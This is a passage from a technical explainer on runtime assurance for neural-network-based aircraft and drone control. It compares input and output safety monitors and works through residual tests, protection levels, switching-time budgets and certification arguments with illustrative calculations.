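where rᵢ is the residual for one coordinate, in pixels, and σᵢ is the standard deviation that the network predicted for it. If the network's errors really have the predicted spread, q follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each extra number. A threshold of 9.2 would then reject 1% of sound predictions. (The printed algorithm has the final comparison the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

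The network was accurate on the 1,261 validation images, with an average error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels depending on the version. In one image, however, it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose could make a runway of the known length look like that, so the residuals were large. Valentin and colleagues then introduced the same error into the predictions for all the images, and the resulting values of q were clearly separated from the original ones.

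This is a good result for a large error at one end of the runway. It doesn't show how many of the network's own errors the test would catch, because the researchers tried only one kind of error, which they introduced themselves.

The test also depends on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. If they are too small, the monitor will raise too many false alarms, and if they are too large, it will miss faults. Valentin and colleagues found the estimates slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. They also warn that on unfamiliar images the network can be wrong while reporting low uncertainty.

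A more basic limit is that the test detects only errors that are inconsistent with one another. Suppose the aircraft is one kilometre from a three-kilometre runway and its camera has a focal length of about 7,350 pixels. Moving the aircraft three metres sideways would shift the near corners by about 22 pixels in the image and the far corners by about 5.5. If the network misplaced the corners by exactly these amounts, the solver would compute a position three metres from the true one, with zero residuals.

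The network is unlikely to make that exact combination of mistakes by chance. But if it marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they would also fit together perfectly. If it shifted all four corners sideways by the same amount, the error would look like a small change in heading. TaxiNet is even harder to check this way because it outputs only two numbers for two unknowns, which leaves no extra number to check for consistency.

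### How large an error could the residual test miss?

GPS systems deal with undetected faults by calculating a protection level. This is a limit that the position error will exceed only with a very small, specified probability, even if the residual test has missed a fault. The system compares the protection level with the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level is higher, the pilot or autopilot has to use another source of position.

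Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derived such limits for runway corners. For each corner, they find the error that would move the estimated position the most while leaving the smallest residual. The protection level is then

PL = gλ + kσ

where g is the position error per unit of residual in that worst case, λ is the largest residual effect that a fault could have and still be likely enough to pass the test, and kσ allows for ordinary noise.

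They calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 50 metres wide and three kilometres long, with noise of one pixel in each coordinate. These are the results two kilometres away, using the four corners:

| What the solver estimates | Along the runway | Sideways and vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | More than 700 m | About 24 to 52 m |
| Position only, with orientation from other instruments | Less than 140 m | About 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically |

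When the solver estimates both position and orientation, the sideways limit is about half the runway's width or more, so it could not rule out a three-metre error. Supplying the orientation reduces the limit enough to rule out such an error. The difference is large because movement and rotation can change the image in similar ways. For example, when the aircraft faces the runway, moving forward shifts the corners much as a slight change in pitch does. But an assured orientation has to come from other instruments, so the tighter limit depends on an independent source.

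Finding more points on the runway also helps. At one kilometre, when the solver estimated both position and orientation, using 30 points instead of four reduced the limit along the runway from more than 400 metres to less than 26.

With only four corners, the method can protect against a fault in one corner but not in two at once, because the other two provide only four numbers, too few to determine six unknowns. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty and that faults are independent. Two corners would then fail together in about six images out of 100 million, which is negligible compared with the permitted risk of one in 100,000.

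Independence is a strong assumption, because snow or glare could easily hide two corners at the same end of the runway. If one fault in ten also affected a second corner, double faults would occur in about four images out of 100,000, which is four times the total permitted risk. GPS has historical data on satellite faults, but there is no comparable record for neural networks that find runway corners. Bruvik and colleagues leave it to future work to measure the fault rate and test the method on real images.

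### Which errors can the aircraft tolerate?

Only some wrong estimates put the aircraft in danger. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues worked out which of TaxiNet's possible errors are dangerous. They modelled the steering software and the aircraft's motion, but not the camera or the network, and let the network's estimates take any value. They then searched for sequences of estimates that would take the aircraft off the taxiway; all other sequences are tolerable.

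The simplest version of the model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right parts. The centre extends 2.7 metres to each side of the line, and the taxiway's edges are 8 metres from the line. The aircraft can point left, straight ahead or right, and must not turn more than 35 degrees from the line. The network can therefore give nine estimates, and the software responds to each by steering left, right or straight ahead.

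| True state of the aircraft | Tolerable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|
| In the centre, pointing straight ahead | 9 |
| In the centre, pointing left or right | 6 |
| On the left or right, pointing straight ahead | 6 |
| On the left or right, pointing towards the nearer edge | 3 |

When the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, one wrong command can't take it off the taxiway, so any estimate is tolerable for one step. When it is on the right and pointing right, only a left turn will keep it on the taxiway. Three estimates produce a left turn, including one that wrongly places the aircraft in the centre but gives the correct heading.

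In this model, the steady three-metre error is harmless. If the aircraft is three metres right of centre and pointing straight ahead, the network places it in the centre, and the software keeps it going straight. If the aircraft begins to turn right, the network estimates the turn correctly and the software steers left. As long as the heading estimate is correct, a steady error of this kind becomes dangerous only above 5.4 metres, when the network can place an aircraft in the left-hand part of the taxiway although it is on the right-hand side.

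Developers can use the tolerable estimates to test the network, and penalise only the errors that matter. They are harder to use in a monitor, because the table requires the aircraft's true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses only the sequence of estimates. It has seven states and works because the aircraft starts from a known position. Each estimate determines the steering command, and each command determines the aircraft's next position in the model. The monitor in effect calculates the position by dead reckoning, from the starting point and the turns made since. The model has no wind or wheel slip, either of which could make the calculated position wrong.

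To find out how often this monitor would stop the aircraft, the team measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and added them to the model. The aircraft never left the taxiway or turned too far. But the probability that the monitor would abort approached 1 as the run got longer. It rose more slowly for a more accurate network.

According to the published error rates, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network reported that it was pointing left 30% of the time. An aircraft in the centre would therefore make an unnecessary right turn at about 29% of steps. This would put it on the right and pointing right, where only three estimates are tolerable. The network would give one of these about 74% of the time, so the monitor would abort in roughly one in four of these cases.

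The monitor can use a finer division of the taxiway. With 101 position intervals instead of three, it had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the same taxiing task with five position intervals.

Engineers can also describe the network's likely errors instead of allowing for any estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a perception contract, which gives, for each true state, a range that should contain the network's estimate. Engineers then prove that the aircraft stays safe for every estimate in the range. A monitor can also use the contract to find which true states could have produced a given estimate, then check the worst of them.

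Earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. The safety proof can be rigorous, but it applies only where the network satisfies the contract, and the evidence for that comes from the conditions in the data. Data from clear days provides little evidence that the network will satisfy the contract in fog. Someone still has to establish that the aircraft is flying in conditions the contract covers, which again requires a check on the inputs.

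### Why use the network at all?

GPS may be accurate enough to show that the network is wrong but not accurate enough to steer the aircraft. In the Collins design, the network handles performance, including precise steering, while the monitors handle safety, which may require less accuracy. Suppose a position source can be wrong by up to three metres. It can't keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but if it places the aircraft within 5 metres of the line, the aircraft must be within 8 metres and therefore on the pavement.

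This argument is weaker on narrower pavement. If the edges were only four metres from the line, the monitor could use the same source to confirm that the aircraft was safe only when the source's reading was within one metre of the line. The monitor would intervene often, even if the network was steering perfectly.

On a crewed aircraft, the pilots can provide the independent check by looking out of the window. Boeing (2025) describes tests of an automatic taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan. The pilots were largely hands-off in the tests, but in service they would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, as they do with an autopilot. An uncrewed aircraft would need another source for this check.

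Camera-based navigation is most valuable where other navigation sources are unavailable or inconvenient. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that when aircraft land automatically using radio signals from the ground, controllers may have to protect areas around the equipment, which can reduce the runway's capacity. A newer system using corrected satellite signals avoids some of these problems but has its own dependencies. A camera could make automatic landing available more often and still work if someone jammed GPS.

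But when GPS fails, a monitor that relies on it also fails. The inertial estimate can cover a short gap, until its error grows as large as the distance to the edge. After that, a taxiing aircraft can stop, while one on approach has to climb away or use another means of landing. The monitor is lost just when the network would be most useful. Checking the runway corners against one another is more promising because the runway's dimensions come from a database rather than a radio signal, but this check can still miss errors that leave the corners consistent with one another.

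Using the camera alongside GPS may be better than treating either as a substitute for the other. Bruvik and colleagues present vision as a complement to satellite navigation, and cite earlier work that improved the integrity check on GPS by treating visual landmarks as extra satellites. The network is then useful even when GPS works well, because comparing the two sources can reveal a fault in either. With only those two sources, though, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

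## How fast must the switch happen?

How fast the switch must happen depends on the aircraft. F3269 sets no maximum time for a handover, because a delay of half a second can be harmless in one aircraft and fatal in another. The designer has to work out how long the system takes to respond, then set the trigger threshold so that the switch starts early enough to allow for that delay.

With an output monitor, engineers can calculate how fast the switch must happen, because the aircraft's speed and acceleration limit how soon it can reach the safety boundary. With an input monitor, there is no similar limit on the time between an unfamiliar image and a dangerous command.

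### The time budget

The 2017 edition of F3269 named and defined the parts of the delay. The current edition omits these definitions, but ASTM's marked-up comparison still shows them. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Part of the delay | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input delay | The sensors and the Input Manager deliver the data | 0.1 s |
| Decision delay | The Safety Monitor decides and the switch acts | 0.1 s |
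| Recovery-function delay | The recovery function begins to manoeuvre the aircraft | 0.2 s |
| **Response time** | The sum of the three delays | **0.4 s** |

The recovery time is longer because it also includes the manoeuvre and, if a person is involved, that person's reaction time. It ends when the recovery function has ensured that the aircraft will not cross its limits. For a drone braking in front of a boundary, that could be the moment it stops.

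The trigger threshold must allow for the whole recovery time, and the designer may add a safety buffer. Each recovery function needs its own calculation because a parachute and a turn take different amounts of time to work. The 2017 edition also advised designers to consider these differences when deciding which recovery function to try first.

The 2021 edition covers timing in two requirements. RTAS-003 requires the designer to "quantify and address" the effect of timing on every RTA component, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. RTAS-008 lists what the recovery process may include: detecting that the aircraft has crossed the threshold, choosing a recovery function, initialising it, switching to it, performing the manoeuvre and, when possible, returning to the nominal region. The standard requires the backup's output to be ready, and the simplest way to achieve this is to keep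 the backup running throughout the flight, which also removes most of the initialisation time.

Appendix X5 of the standard gives an example of how to implement the timing requirement, according to the contents list on ASTM's page. The appendices are not mandatory, so the example does not set a limit for other aircraft. NASA's recommendations, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, also give no figure. They say only that the monitor must detect a coming violation and call the backup in time to keep the operation safe.

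### What a delay costs a drone

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second straight towards a boundary, and can accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared. (These numbers are illustrative too.) In the worst case, the network accelerates towards the boundary until the backup takes over. If v is the speed, a the acceleration and T the response time, the drone needs

v²/2a + 2vT + aT²

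The first term is the braking distance without any delay, and the other two are the cost of the delay.

| Response time | Distance flown before braking | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 20 m/s | 50 m | 50 m |
| 0.4 s | 8 m | 21.6 m/s | 58 m | 67 m |
| 1.4 s | 32 m | 25.6 m/s | 82 m | 114 m |

A delay of 0.4 seconds adds about twice the 8 metres that the drone covers in that time, because the drone also gains speed that it then has to lose. The last row could be the same system with one more second for a remote pilot to react, which adds 47 metres.

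Designers can reduce this distance without faster electronics by limiting what the network may do near the boundary. If a limiter stopped the network from accelerating the aircraft towards the boundary, the network could at worst hold the aircraft's speed. The two delays would then require 8 and 28 metres instead of 17 and 64.

The same formula can give a deadline. If the drone is 100 metres from the boundary, it has 50 metres to spare, and the backup has to start braking within about 1.1 seconds. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) uses this idea more generally. Engineers convert the safe set into time limits before the flight, so the onboard scheduling software needs only those limits and doesn't have to model the aircraft's motion. If a new calculation arrives late or the system rejects it, a fallback takes over.

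*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) instead calculates the switching time while a robot is operating. The robot can take any action as long as a certified switch to its recovery mode is still possible. The method needs an accurate model only of the recovery mode. But on an aircraft with a slow switch, designers would still need some limit on what the network can do before the recovery mode takes effect, for the reason the drone example shows.

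### Unstable aircraft and taxiing aircraft

Some aircraft are unstable without constant correction, so a small error in attitude grows by itself. Suppose the error doubles every 0.2 seconds, and the limit is four times the trigger threshold. The error reaches the limit after two doublings, which take 0.4 seconds. In general, the time available is

t₂ × log₂(limit / threshold)

where t₂ is the doubling time. A system with a response time of 0.4 seconds would use up all of it, and the backup would start work just as the aircraft reached its limit.

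Lowering the threshold helps much less here than it does for the drone. If the limit is 20 degrees, a threshold of 5 degrees leaves 0.4 seconds before the aircraft reaches the limit. A full second would require a threshold of about 0.6 degrees, and ordinary turbulence might then trigger the backup constantly. So the designer of an unstable aircraft mostly has to make the system respond faster. Another option is to keep the network away from the controls that stabilise the aircraft. If the network only suggests headings to a conventional autopilot, the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable while the monitor runs its checks.

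Taxiing allows much more time to switch. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If it is pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts about 2.2 metres sideways while stopping. Each second of delay before braking adds 0.9 metres of sideways drift. With 8 metres of pavement on each side, an aircraft that started on the centreline could wait more than six seconds before braking and still stop on the pavement.

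That assumes the heading stays at 5 degrees. The aircraft drifts faster if the network keeps turning it, so a real calculation would have to use the tightest turn the network could command. Slowing down first, as the Collins taxiing system could, leaves more time. From 5 metres per second, the same aircraft would drift only about half a metre while stopping.

### How often to check, and how far ahead to look

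A monitor that checks every half second may notice a problem almost half a second after it begins, so the interval between checks belongs in the budget. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) examines this for vehicles that have to keep a safe distance from one another. It sorts situations by how many mistakes the monitor can afford:

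- In a "safer" situation, the monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles before the vehicle breaks the distance rule.
- In a "safe" one, it can misjudge the risk for one cycle.
- In an "unsafe" one, it has to be right every time.

If the monitor checks only once every four cycles, it can miss the change from safer to safe and trigger the backup too late. The interval also has to work for every speed and acceleration in the intended operating conditions, so the fastest case determines how short it must be. But a shorter interval gives the monitor less time to finish each calculation. One possible compromise is to require the monitor to detect any rise in risk of at least two levels.

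Predicting further ahead also gains time, though it can cause more false alarms. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared monitors that predicted one, two, four, six or eight steps ahead in a driving simulation. With one or two steps, the monitor called the fallback often but too late to save the mission. On runs without faults, the false-rejection rate was 1% with one step, 8% with four and 11% with six.

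The paper recommends four steps as the best compromise, but the evidence for that choice is weak. With eight steps, the false-rejection rate fell back to 2% and all the normal missions succeeded. The published success rates are also all consistent with only six runs per setting, which would be too few to rank the settings.

### Can an input monitor warn earlier?

An input monitor can sometimes trigger the switch before the network gives a bad command. For example, if a drone flies into fog, the monitor may reject the first foggy image and let the backup take over. An output monitor can't react until the command or the aircraft's movement becomes dangerous.

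Nobody can say how much time the early warning provides. The network may fly well in fog for ten minutes, or it may misread the first foggy image and immediately turn towards the town. If the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds and the image monitor takes 0.5 seconds to raise an alarm, the warning can come after ten bad commands. The designer can calculate a trigger threshold from the drone's speed and braking, but has no formula for converting an image's novelty score into seconds before a hazard.

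Image monitors can also delay the switch because they may need several images to avoid false alarms. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary ones. If one rejected image triggers a handover, there will be a false alarm about every ten seconds. A designer might therefore require three rejected images in a row, which adds only 0.2 seconds of delay. If the monitor's errors were independent, false alarms would then occur about once every 28 hours. Because consecutive images look much alike, the errors aren't independent, so false alarms would be more frequent than that and the designer might have to require more images.

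Averaging the novelty score also delays the alarm. If the monitor averages over one second and the threshold is halfway between the normal score and the foggy one, a sudden change takes about half a second to trigger an alarm. For the drone at 20 metres per second, that delay could use up 21 metres.

Output monitors that smooth noisy measurements have the same problem. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of monitors for mobile phone networks, points out that an estimate based on a window of L samples describes the state L − 1 steps earlier. At 20 samples a second, a ten-sample window is 0.45 seconds behind, and the designer has to count this as part of the switching delay. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also leaves less time to switch, because the system is closer to its limit when the alarm comes. Unlike the designer of an input monitor, the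 designer of an output monitor can include both effects in a calculation that already has a physical limit in it.

*RESCUE* (2026), a robotics study, gives some idea of how often alarms come too late. It tested monitors on robots controlled by neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements. For each failed attempt, it looked for the recoverability horizon, the latest tested point at which the attempt could still have been saved. In one setting, every real monitor raised the alarm after this horizon in more than half of the attempts that had both an alarm and a horizon.

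*RESCUE* cautions that this doesn't prove the monitors were slow, because the horizon often closed early. That caveat is reasonable, but it doesn't help a designer who needs the alarm to come in time. The study also found that one monitor, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, had a rate of 26.5% in the tests.

Its most useful result may be about how researchers score monitors. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress scored 0.979 at separating failures from successes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But every failure in the data had run until the time limit, so the monitor could do well just because failed attempts were long. Correcting for length lowered the score to 0.637. A high detection score for whole flights would likewise be poor evidence that an aircraft's monitor warns early enough.

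### When the delay varies

The budget so far has used a fixed worst-case delay. That suits a simple comparison between a position and a boundary, which takes about the same time on every cycle. But a statistical detector may flag one fault immediately, another after two seconds and a third not at all.

According to Al-Eryani, S. Kaczmarek (*Neurocomputing*, 2026) treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with three measured properties: how often it misses a problem, how often it raises a false alarm, and how its detection delay varies. Kaczmarek uses these to derive an upper limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period, which Al-Eryani calls the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

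A much simpler calculation shows why all the measurements matter. (It is not Kaczmarek's formula.) Suppose the network heads for the boundary once in every 100 flight hours. The monitor misses 1% of these events, and on another 2% the alarm comes too late for the backup to help. The aircraft then crosses the boundary at a rate of

0.01 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.0003 per hour

or about once in 3,300 hours. Late alarms cause twice as many failures as missed ones here, so a test that recorded only whether the monitor eventually raised an alarm would overlook most of the risk. If crossing the boundary were catastrophic, the target of one failure in a billion hours would allow the monitor to be late or silent only once in ten million events.

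Such a calculation is also valid only if the rates measured in testing hold in service. For an output monitor, the delay comes mainly from sensors and computers that engineers can test thoroughly. For an image monitor, the delay depends on the content of the camera images, and a new kind of fault could have a very different delay.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* makes this dependence explicit. It limits the probability that its monitor stays silent although the error in the perception network's estimate has left the permitted range. In simplified form, the limit is

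δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where δ is the miss rate the developers choose, n is the number of examples used to calibrate the monitor, and D measures how much the faults in service differ from those in calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ at 5% and 99 examples, the limit is 6% if the faults are of the same kind. With an entirely new kind of fault, D could be close to 1, and the formula would guarantee nothing.

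### The flight-test warning system

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* includes late alerts in its miss rate. Its warning system must alert the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft becomes unsafe, so an alert that comes only 0.1 seconds before counts as a miss.

The researchers tested the system on a simulated manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The aircraft's characteristics varied from run to run, as they would for a test pilot flying a new design. A run became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration due to gravity.

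The system makes its quarter-second prediction with a simple linear model from the last three sets of readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart. It compares the prediction with the nearest safe and nearest unsafe examples and converts the difference into a risk figure for the pilot.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores of unsafe flights. If a new unsafe flight is of the same kind as the 50 in the data, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The developers can therefore set the alert threshold so that at most, say, 10% of unsafe flights get no timely warning.

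The number of unsafe flights in the data limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. With 50 unsafe flights, it can't guarantee a rate below one in 51, or about 2%, unless it always raises an alert. To guarantee one in a million, developers would need about a million unsafe flights. A fast simulator might be able to generate that many, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurately the simulator represents real flights.

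The researchers also tried simpler monitors. One compared the predicted sideways acceleration with the limit, and it was the only alternative that their method did not beat. Another used the current acceleration without predicting anything, and did worse. So when engineers can write the limit down, checking a short-term prediction against it seems to work at least as well as comparison with past failures. The more elaborate method is meant for limits that are hard to write down, such as the point at which an experienced pilot would stop the manoeuvre.

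### When a pilot is the backup

A warning 0.25 seconds ahead gives a pilot very little time to respond. A person takes about that long just to press a button when an expected light comes on, and a pilot also has to understand the warning and move the controls. The monitor would have to predict further ahead to be useful in a cockpit, and those predictions would be harder to get right.

*Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance* (Skoog and Hook, 2019) studied a pilot as the backup for a low-cost autopilot in small aircraft. If the autopilot was steering the aircraft into danger, a monitor would disconnect it and return control to the pilot. Skoog and Hook calculated the recoverable region for the aircraft's rolling motion in three cases, which were no recovery, an ideal recovery that starts immediately, and an ideal recovery that starts after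 the pilot's reaction time. The recoverable region with the reaction time was smaller than with an immediate recovery but larger than with no recovery.

Suppose an aircraft must not bank by more than 60 degrees. It is rolling toward that limit at 20 degrees per second, and the recovery can slow the roll by 40 degrees per second every second. The aircraft rolls another 5 degrees before the roll stops, so at this roll rate the region from which it can recover shrinks to 55 degrees of bank.

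| Reaction time | Further roll before recovery is complete | Latest bank angle for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5° | 55° |
| 1 s | 25° | 35° |
| 3 s | 65° | 5° in the opposite direction |

If the pilot took three seconds to react, the monitor would have to warn them before the wings passed level. No sensible threshold would trigger a warning that early, so an automatic backup would have to act first.

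The reaction-time calculation also assumes that the pilot reacts. In the F-16 over Arizona, a warning sounded in the cockpit and the instructor called over the radio three times, but the student was unconscious. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a safety pilot who can take over from any system as the usual arrangement in flight-test programmes for autonomous aircraft. But a pilot on a routine flight may not be watching for trouble the way a test pilot is.

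### Switching smoothly

A fast switch can cause problems of its own. If the network is banking the aircraft hard to the right and the backup's first command is to roll left, the controls may jump from one side to the other. RTAS-004 requires the designer to prevent harmful transients (brief disturbances like this one) whenever control passes from one source to another.

Some transients come from errors the backup has accumulated before it takes over. Many controllers add up past errors and use the total to correct steady disturbances such as wind. If the backup runs in the background while the network is flying, it may keep adding up errors it cannot correct. The total can then be very large when the backup takes over, and so can its first command. The usual remedy is to keep resetting the total so that the backup would start from the network's current command.

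The system can also change gradually from one command to the other, but this takes time. If the drone is flying at 20 metres per second, responds after 0.4 seconds and then takes another half second to go from full acceleration to full braking, it needs about 78 metres to stop instead of 67. The designer has to include the extra 11 metres in the threshold.

Repeated switching, or chattering, can be worse than one rough handover. Two controllers that each keep an aircraft stable on their own can make it unstable if the system alternates between them quickly. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* recommends that switching should not introduce instability, and treats RTAS-004 as covering this. Each handover also adds a risk of failure. If one handover in 10,000 failed, a flight with one handover would have a 0.01% chance of a failure, and a flight with 100 would have about a 1% chance.

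### Handing control back

The handover to the backup has to be quick, but there is rarely any hurry to return control to the network. A designer can therefore put most of the protection against chattering on the way back, where waiting doesn't use up the safety margin. The drone's monitor might return control only when three conditions hold:

- The drone is well clear of the threshold.
- The drone has been there for a minimum time, such as five seconds.
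- The network's current commands would pass the monitor's test. The monitor can check this because the network can keep running while the backup flies.

Under requirement SM-006 of F3269, the monitor must support returning control from the recovery function to the complex function. Read literally, this would rule out a drone whose only backup is a parachute, but SM-005 makes returning control a goal to be met "if possible", and ASTM says elsewhere that it may not be desirable. The 2017 edition was clearer because it divided recovery functions into temporary ones, which give control back, and terminal ones, which keep it until the flight ends.

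The 2017 edition also suggested that repeated recoveries in one mission may be a sign that the complex function isn't working properly. A designer could turn this into a rule that disconnects the network for the rest of the flight after, say, the third recovery. That would stop chattering caused by the network repeatedly choosing the same route through the town.

Knowing when to return control to the network is harder after an alarm from an input monitor. In patchy fog, the images may alternate between familiar and unfamiliar every few seconds. A minimum waiting time would at least keep control from switching each time the images do. A network that uses earlier images may also keep a wrong estimate for a while after the view has cleared, so output monitors need to keep running after the network resumes control, as they did in the Collins taxiing system.

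## Which side gives the stronger certification argument?

Monitoring outputs gives the stronger certification argument for any danger that designers can express as a limit on the aircraft. They can measure how close the aircraft is to that limit and verify a backup that keeps the aircraft within it, without knowing how the network works. Monitoring inputs also requires evidence that the network is correct on familiar data, and the network needs a monitor because that evidence is missing.

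### The two arguments

Suppose a company wants to show that a network can fly a drone without harming anyone in a nearby town. With an output monitor, the argument has five premises:

1. The predefined bounds capture the hazards, so a drone that stays within them is safe.
2. The recoverable set is correct, so the backup really can keep the drone within the bounds from every state in it.
3. The monitor has the drone's true state, to within a known error.
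4. The developers built the monitor, the switch and the backup to the required assurance level.
5. The handover happens before the drone leaves the recoverable set.

As in the earlier proof, it follows that the drone stays within its bounds whatever the network commands within its permitted range.

With an input monitor, the argument has three premises:

1. The detector rejects all unfamiliar data to which the network would respond dangerously.
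2. The backup can keep the drone safe from the moment the detector rejects the data.
3. The network responds safely to all familiar data.

The developers also have to build the detector and the backup properly and switch in time, as they would with an output monitor.

It is hard to show that a detector catches every harmful departure. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) points out that many detectors of unfamiliar data are themselves learned, which brings back the problem of assuring a learned component. Designers could check the operating conditions instead, but they would have to describe those conditions completely, which is difficult when the input comes from a camera.

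The premise about the backup is harder to establish than it looks, because an input monitor does nothing to keep the drone in a state from which the backup can recover it. Suppose the drone is flying towards the boundary at 20 metres per second in clear weather and needs 50 metres to stop. It enters fog 30 metres from the boundary. The detector rejects the first foggy image and the backup brakes at once, but the drone still crosses the boundary. To rule this out, the company must either prove that the network never flies the drone too fast near the boundary or add an output monitor that stops it from doing so.

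### Why familiar data is no easier

Limiting the claim to familiar data leaves the original certification problem almost unchanged. Developers were already asking to use the network only in conditions for which they had trained it. They could not trace its weights to requirements or show that no dangerous response remained, and both tasks are just as hard for familiar images. The runway detector described earlier was wrong on about a fifth of even its clean test images.

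Testing can't provide the missing evidence at the highest assurance levels. If a network makes no errors in n independent tests, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one dangerous error per billion flight hours would therefore take about three billion flight hours without a dangerous error. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

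A company could accept some errors on familiar data and try to keep the total risk low. Let f be the number of dangerous mistakes per hour that the network makes on familiar data, and u the number on unfamiliar data. If the detector misses a share m of the mistakes on unfamiliar data, the rate that remains is

f + mu

With an output monitor, let s be the share of dangerous mistakes that the monitor and backup fail to stop. The rate that remains is

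s(f + u)

Suppose the network makes one dangerous mistake every 100 hours, and 80% of these mistakes happen on familiar data. A perfect novelty detector would still leave one dangerous mistake every 125 hours. An output monitor and backup that together fail once in 1,000 attempts would leave one every 100,000 hours. Improving the detector can't prevent the mistakes on familiar data, while improving the output monitor or the backup reduces the rate of all dangerous mistakes.

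This calculation favours the output side only if s is small for the mistakes the network actually makes. If glare causes errors in both the network and the monitor, the monitor may fail just when it is needed.

### An assurance case for a filtered neural controller

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents an output-side argument for a neural network whose commands pass through a safety filter, which changes a command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft recoverable. The paper compares the design with MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria.

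Those criteria assume that engineers can verify the controller directly. Engineers usually reason that the flight will be safe if the controller and the vehicle each have certain properties. With a filter, they verify the filter as well, and can then rely on simpler properties of the controller and the vehicle.

Rowanhill and colleagues found two criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook that a complex network could not easily meet by the listed methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires developers to evaluate the software for hazardous events, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the functions of the system. For both, they replaced direct verification of the network with an argument about the filter.

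The argument starts from the claim that the combined system is safe even when the network gives an unsafe command. Simulations and tests support this claim for representative cases but can't establish it for every case. The rest of the support comes from the mathematics of the filter. All commands pass through it, it outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and if the aircraft is within those constraints now, the filter can find a command that keeps it within them at the next step.

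That last point depends on barrier functions, which measure how far the aircraft is from losing its ability to recover. Developers have to show that each function is correct and that the filter can satisfy all of their constraints together. One constraint might require a drone to turn left to avoid a town while another requires it to turn right to avoid a helicopter. Each constraint could be correct, but together they would leave the filter with no acceptable command.

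The published case lists the evidence that developers need for the barrier functions. These are some of the items:

| What the developers must show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The safety constraint is correct | Written specification, peer review, sign-off by the authority |
| The vehicle model is good enough | Analysis of the model, more detailed simulation |
| The model of outside disturbances is good enough | Table of limits, review of standards and literature, expert review |
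| The barrier function follows from the constraint and the models | Mathematical derivation, peer and expert review |
| The vehicle follows commands closely enough | Simulation results, checks that the simulation is valid |

Engineers already know how to produce these kinds of evidence, none of which requires explaining the network's weights. But someone still has to judge whether a model is "good enough", and a mistake in that judgment would undermine the mathematics.

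Rowanhill and colleagues acknowledge that their argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. They also developed it for an abstract design rather than a particular aircraft, so developers can use it to work out what evidence to collect, but it is not itself an approval.

The FAA is also exploring arguments of this form. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues use premise-based arguments to examine the safety of an AI-assisted system that aligns an aircraft with the runway.

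### Hazards that nobody listed

A perfect geofence monitor will keep a drone away from a town, but it won't stop the drone from hitting a helicopter inside the permitted area. Any aircraft safety assessment can miss a hazard. The risk may be greater with a learned controller, because it can fly in ways its designers never considered.

An output monitor doesn't need to reproduce the network's calculation, but its designers have to define what counts as a safe output, which Fenn and colleagues see as the main difficulty with this approach. Defining a safe output is harder if the monitor has no access to the data the network used. For example, whether a steep descent is safe may depend on whether there is an open field or a crane below the aircraft.

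The S-TEC 55X, an older certified autopilot on a test Cessna described by Skoog and Hook, receives no airspeed data. If the pilot asks for a climb and sets too little power, the autopilot can slow the aircraft until it stalls. With the flaps up, the proposed output monitor would disconnect the autopilot before the speed fell below 80 knots, 20 knots above the stall. A check on the autopilot's inputs would probably find nothing unusual, since airspeed is not among them. The output monitor would catch the problem only because someone included a minimum speed in its list of limits.

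An input monitor may reject unfamiliar data even if nobody has worked out what danger the data could cause, so it could prevent an accident caused by a hazard missing from the hazard list. But a certification argument needs more than the possibility of preventing an accident by chance, and nobody can say in advance which unlisted hazards would come with unfamiliar data.

### Measurements that the monitor can't trust

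The output argument also fails if the monitor gets the aircraft's position from the network it is checking, which is why the taxiing systems described earlier needed an independent estimate. Even with several sensors, that estimate may not be reliable if an attacker can tamper with some of them.

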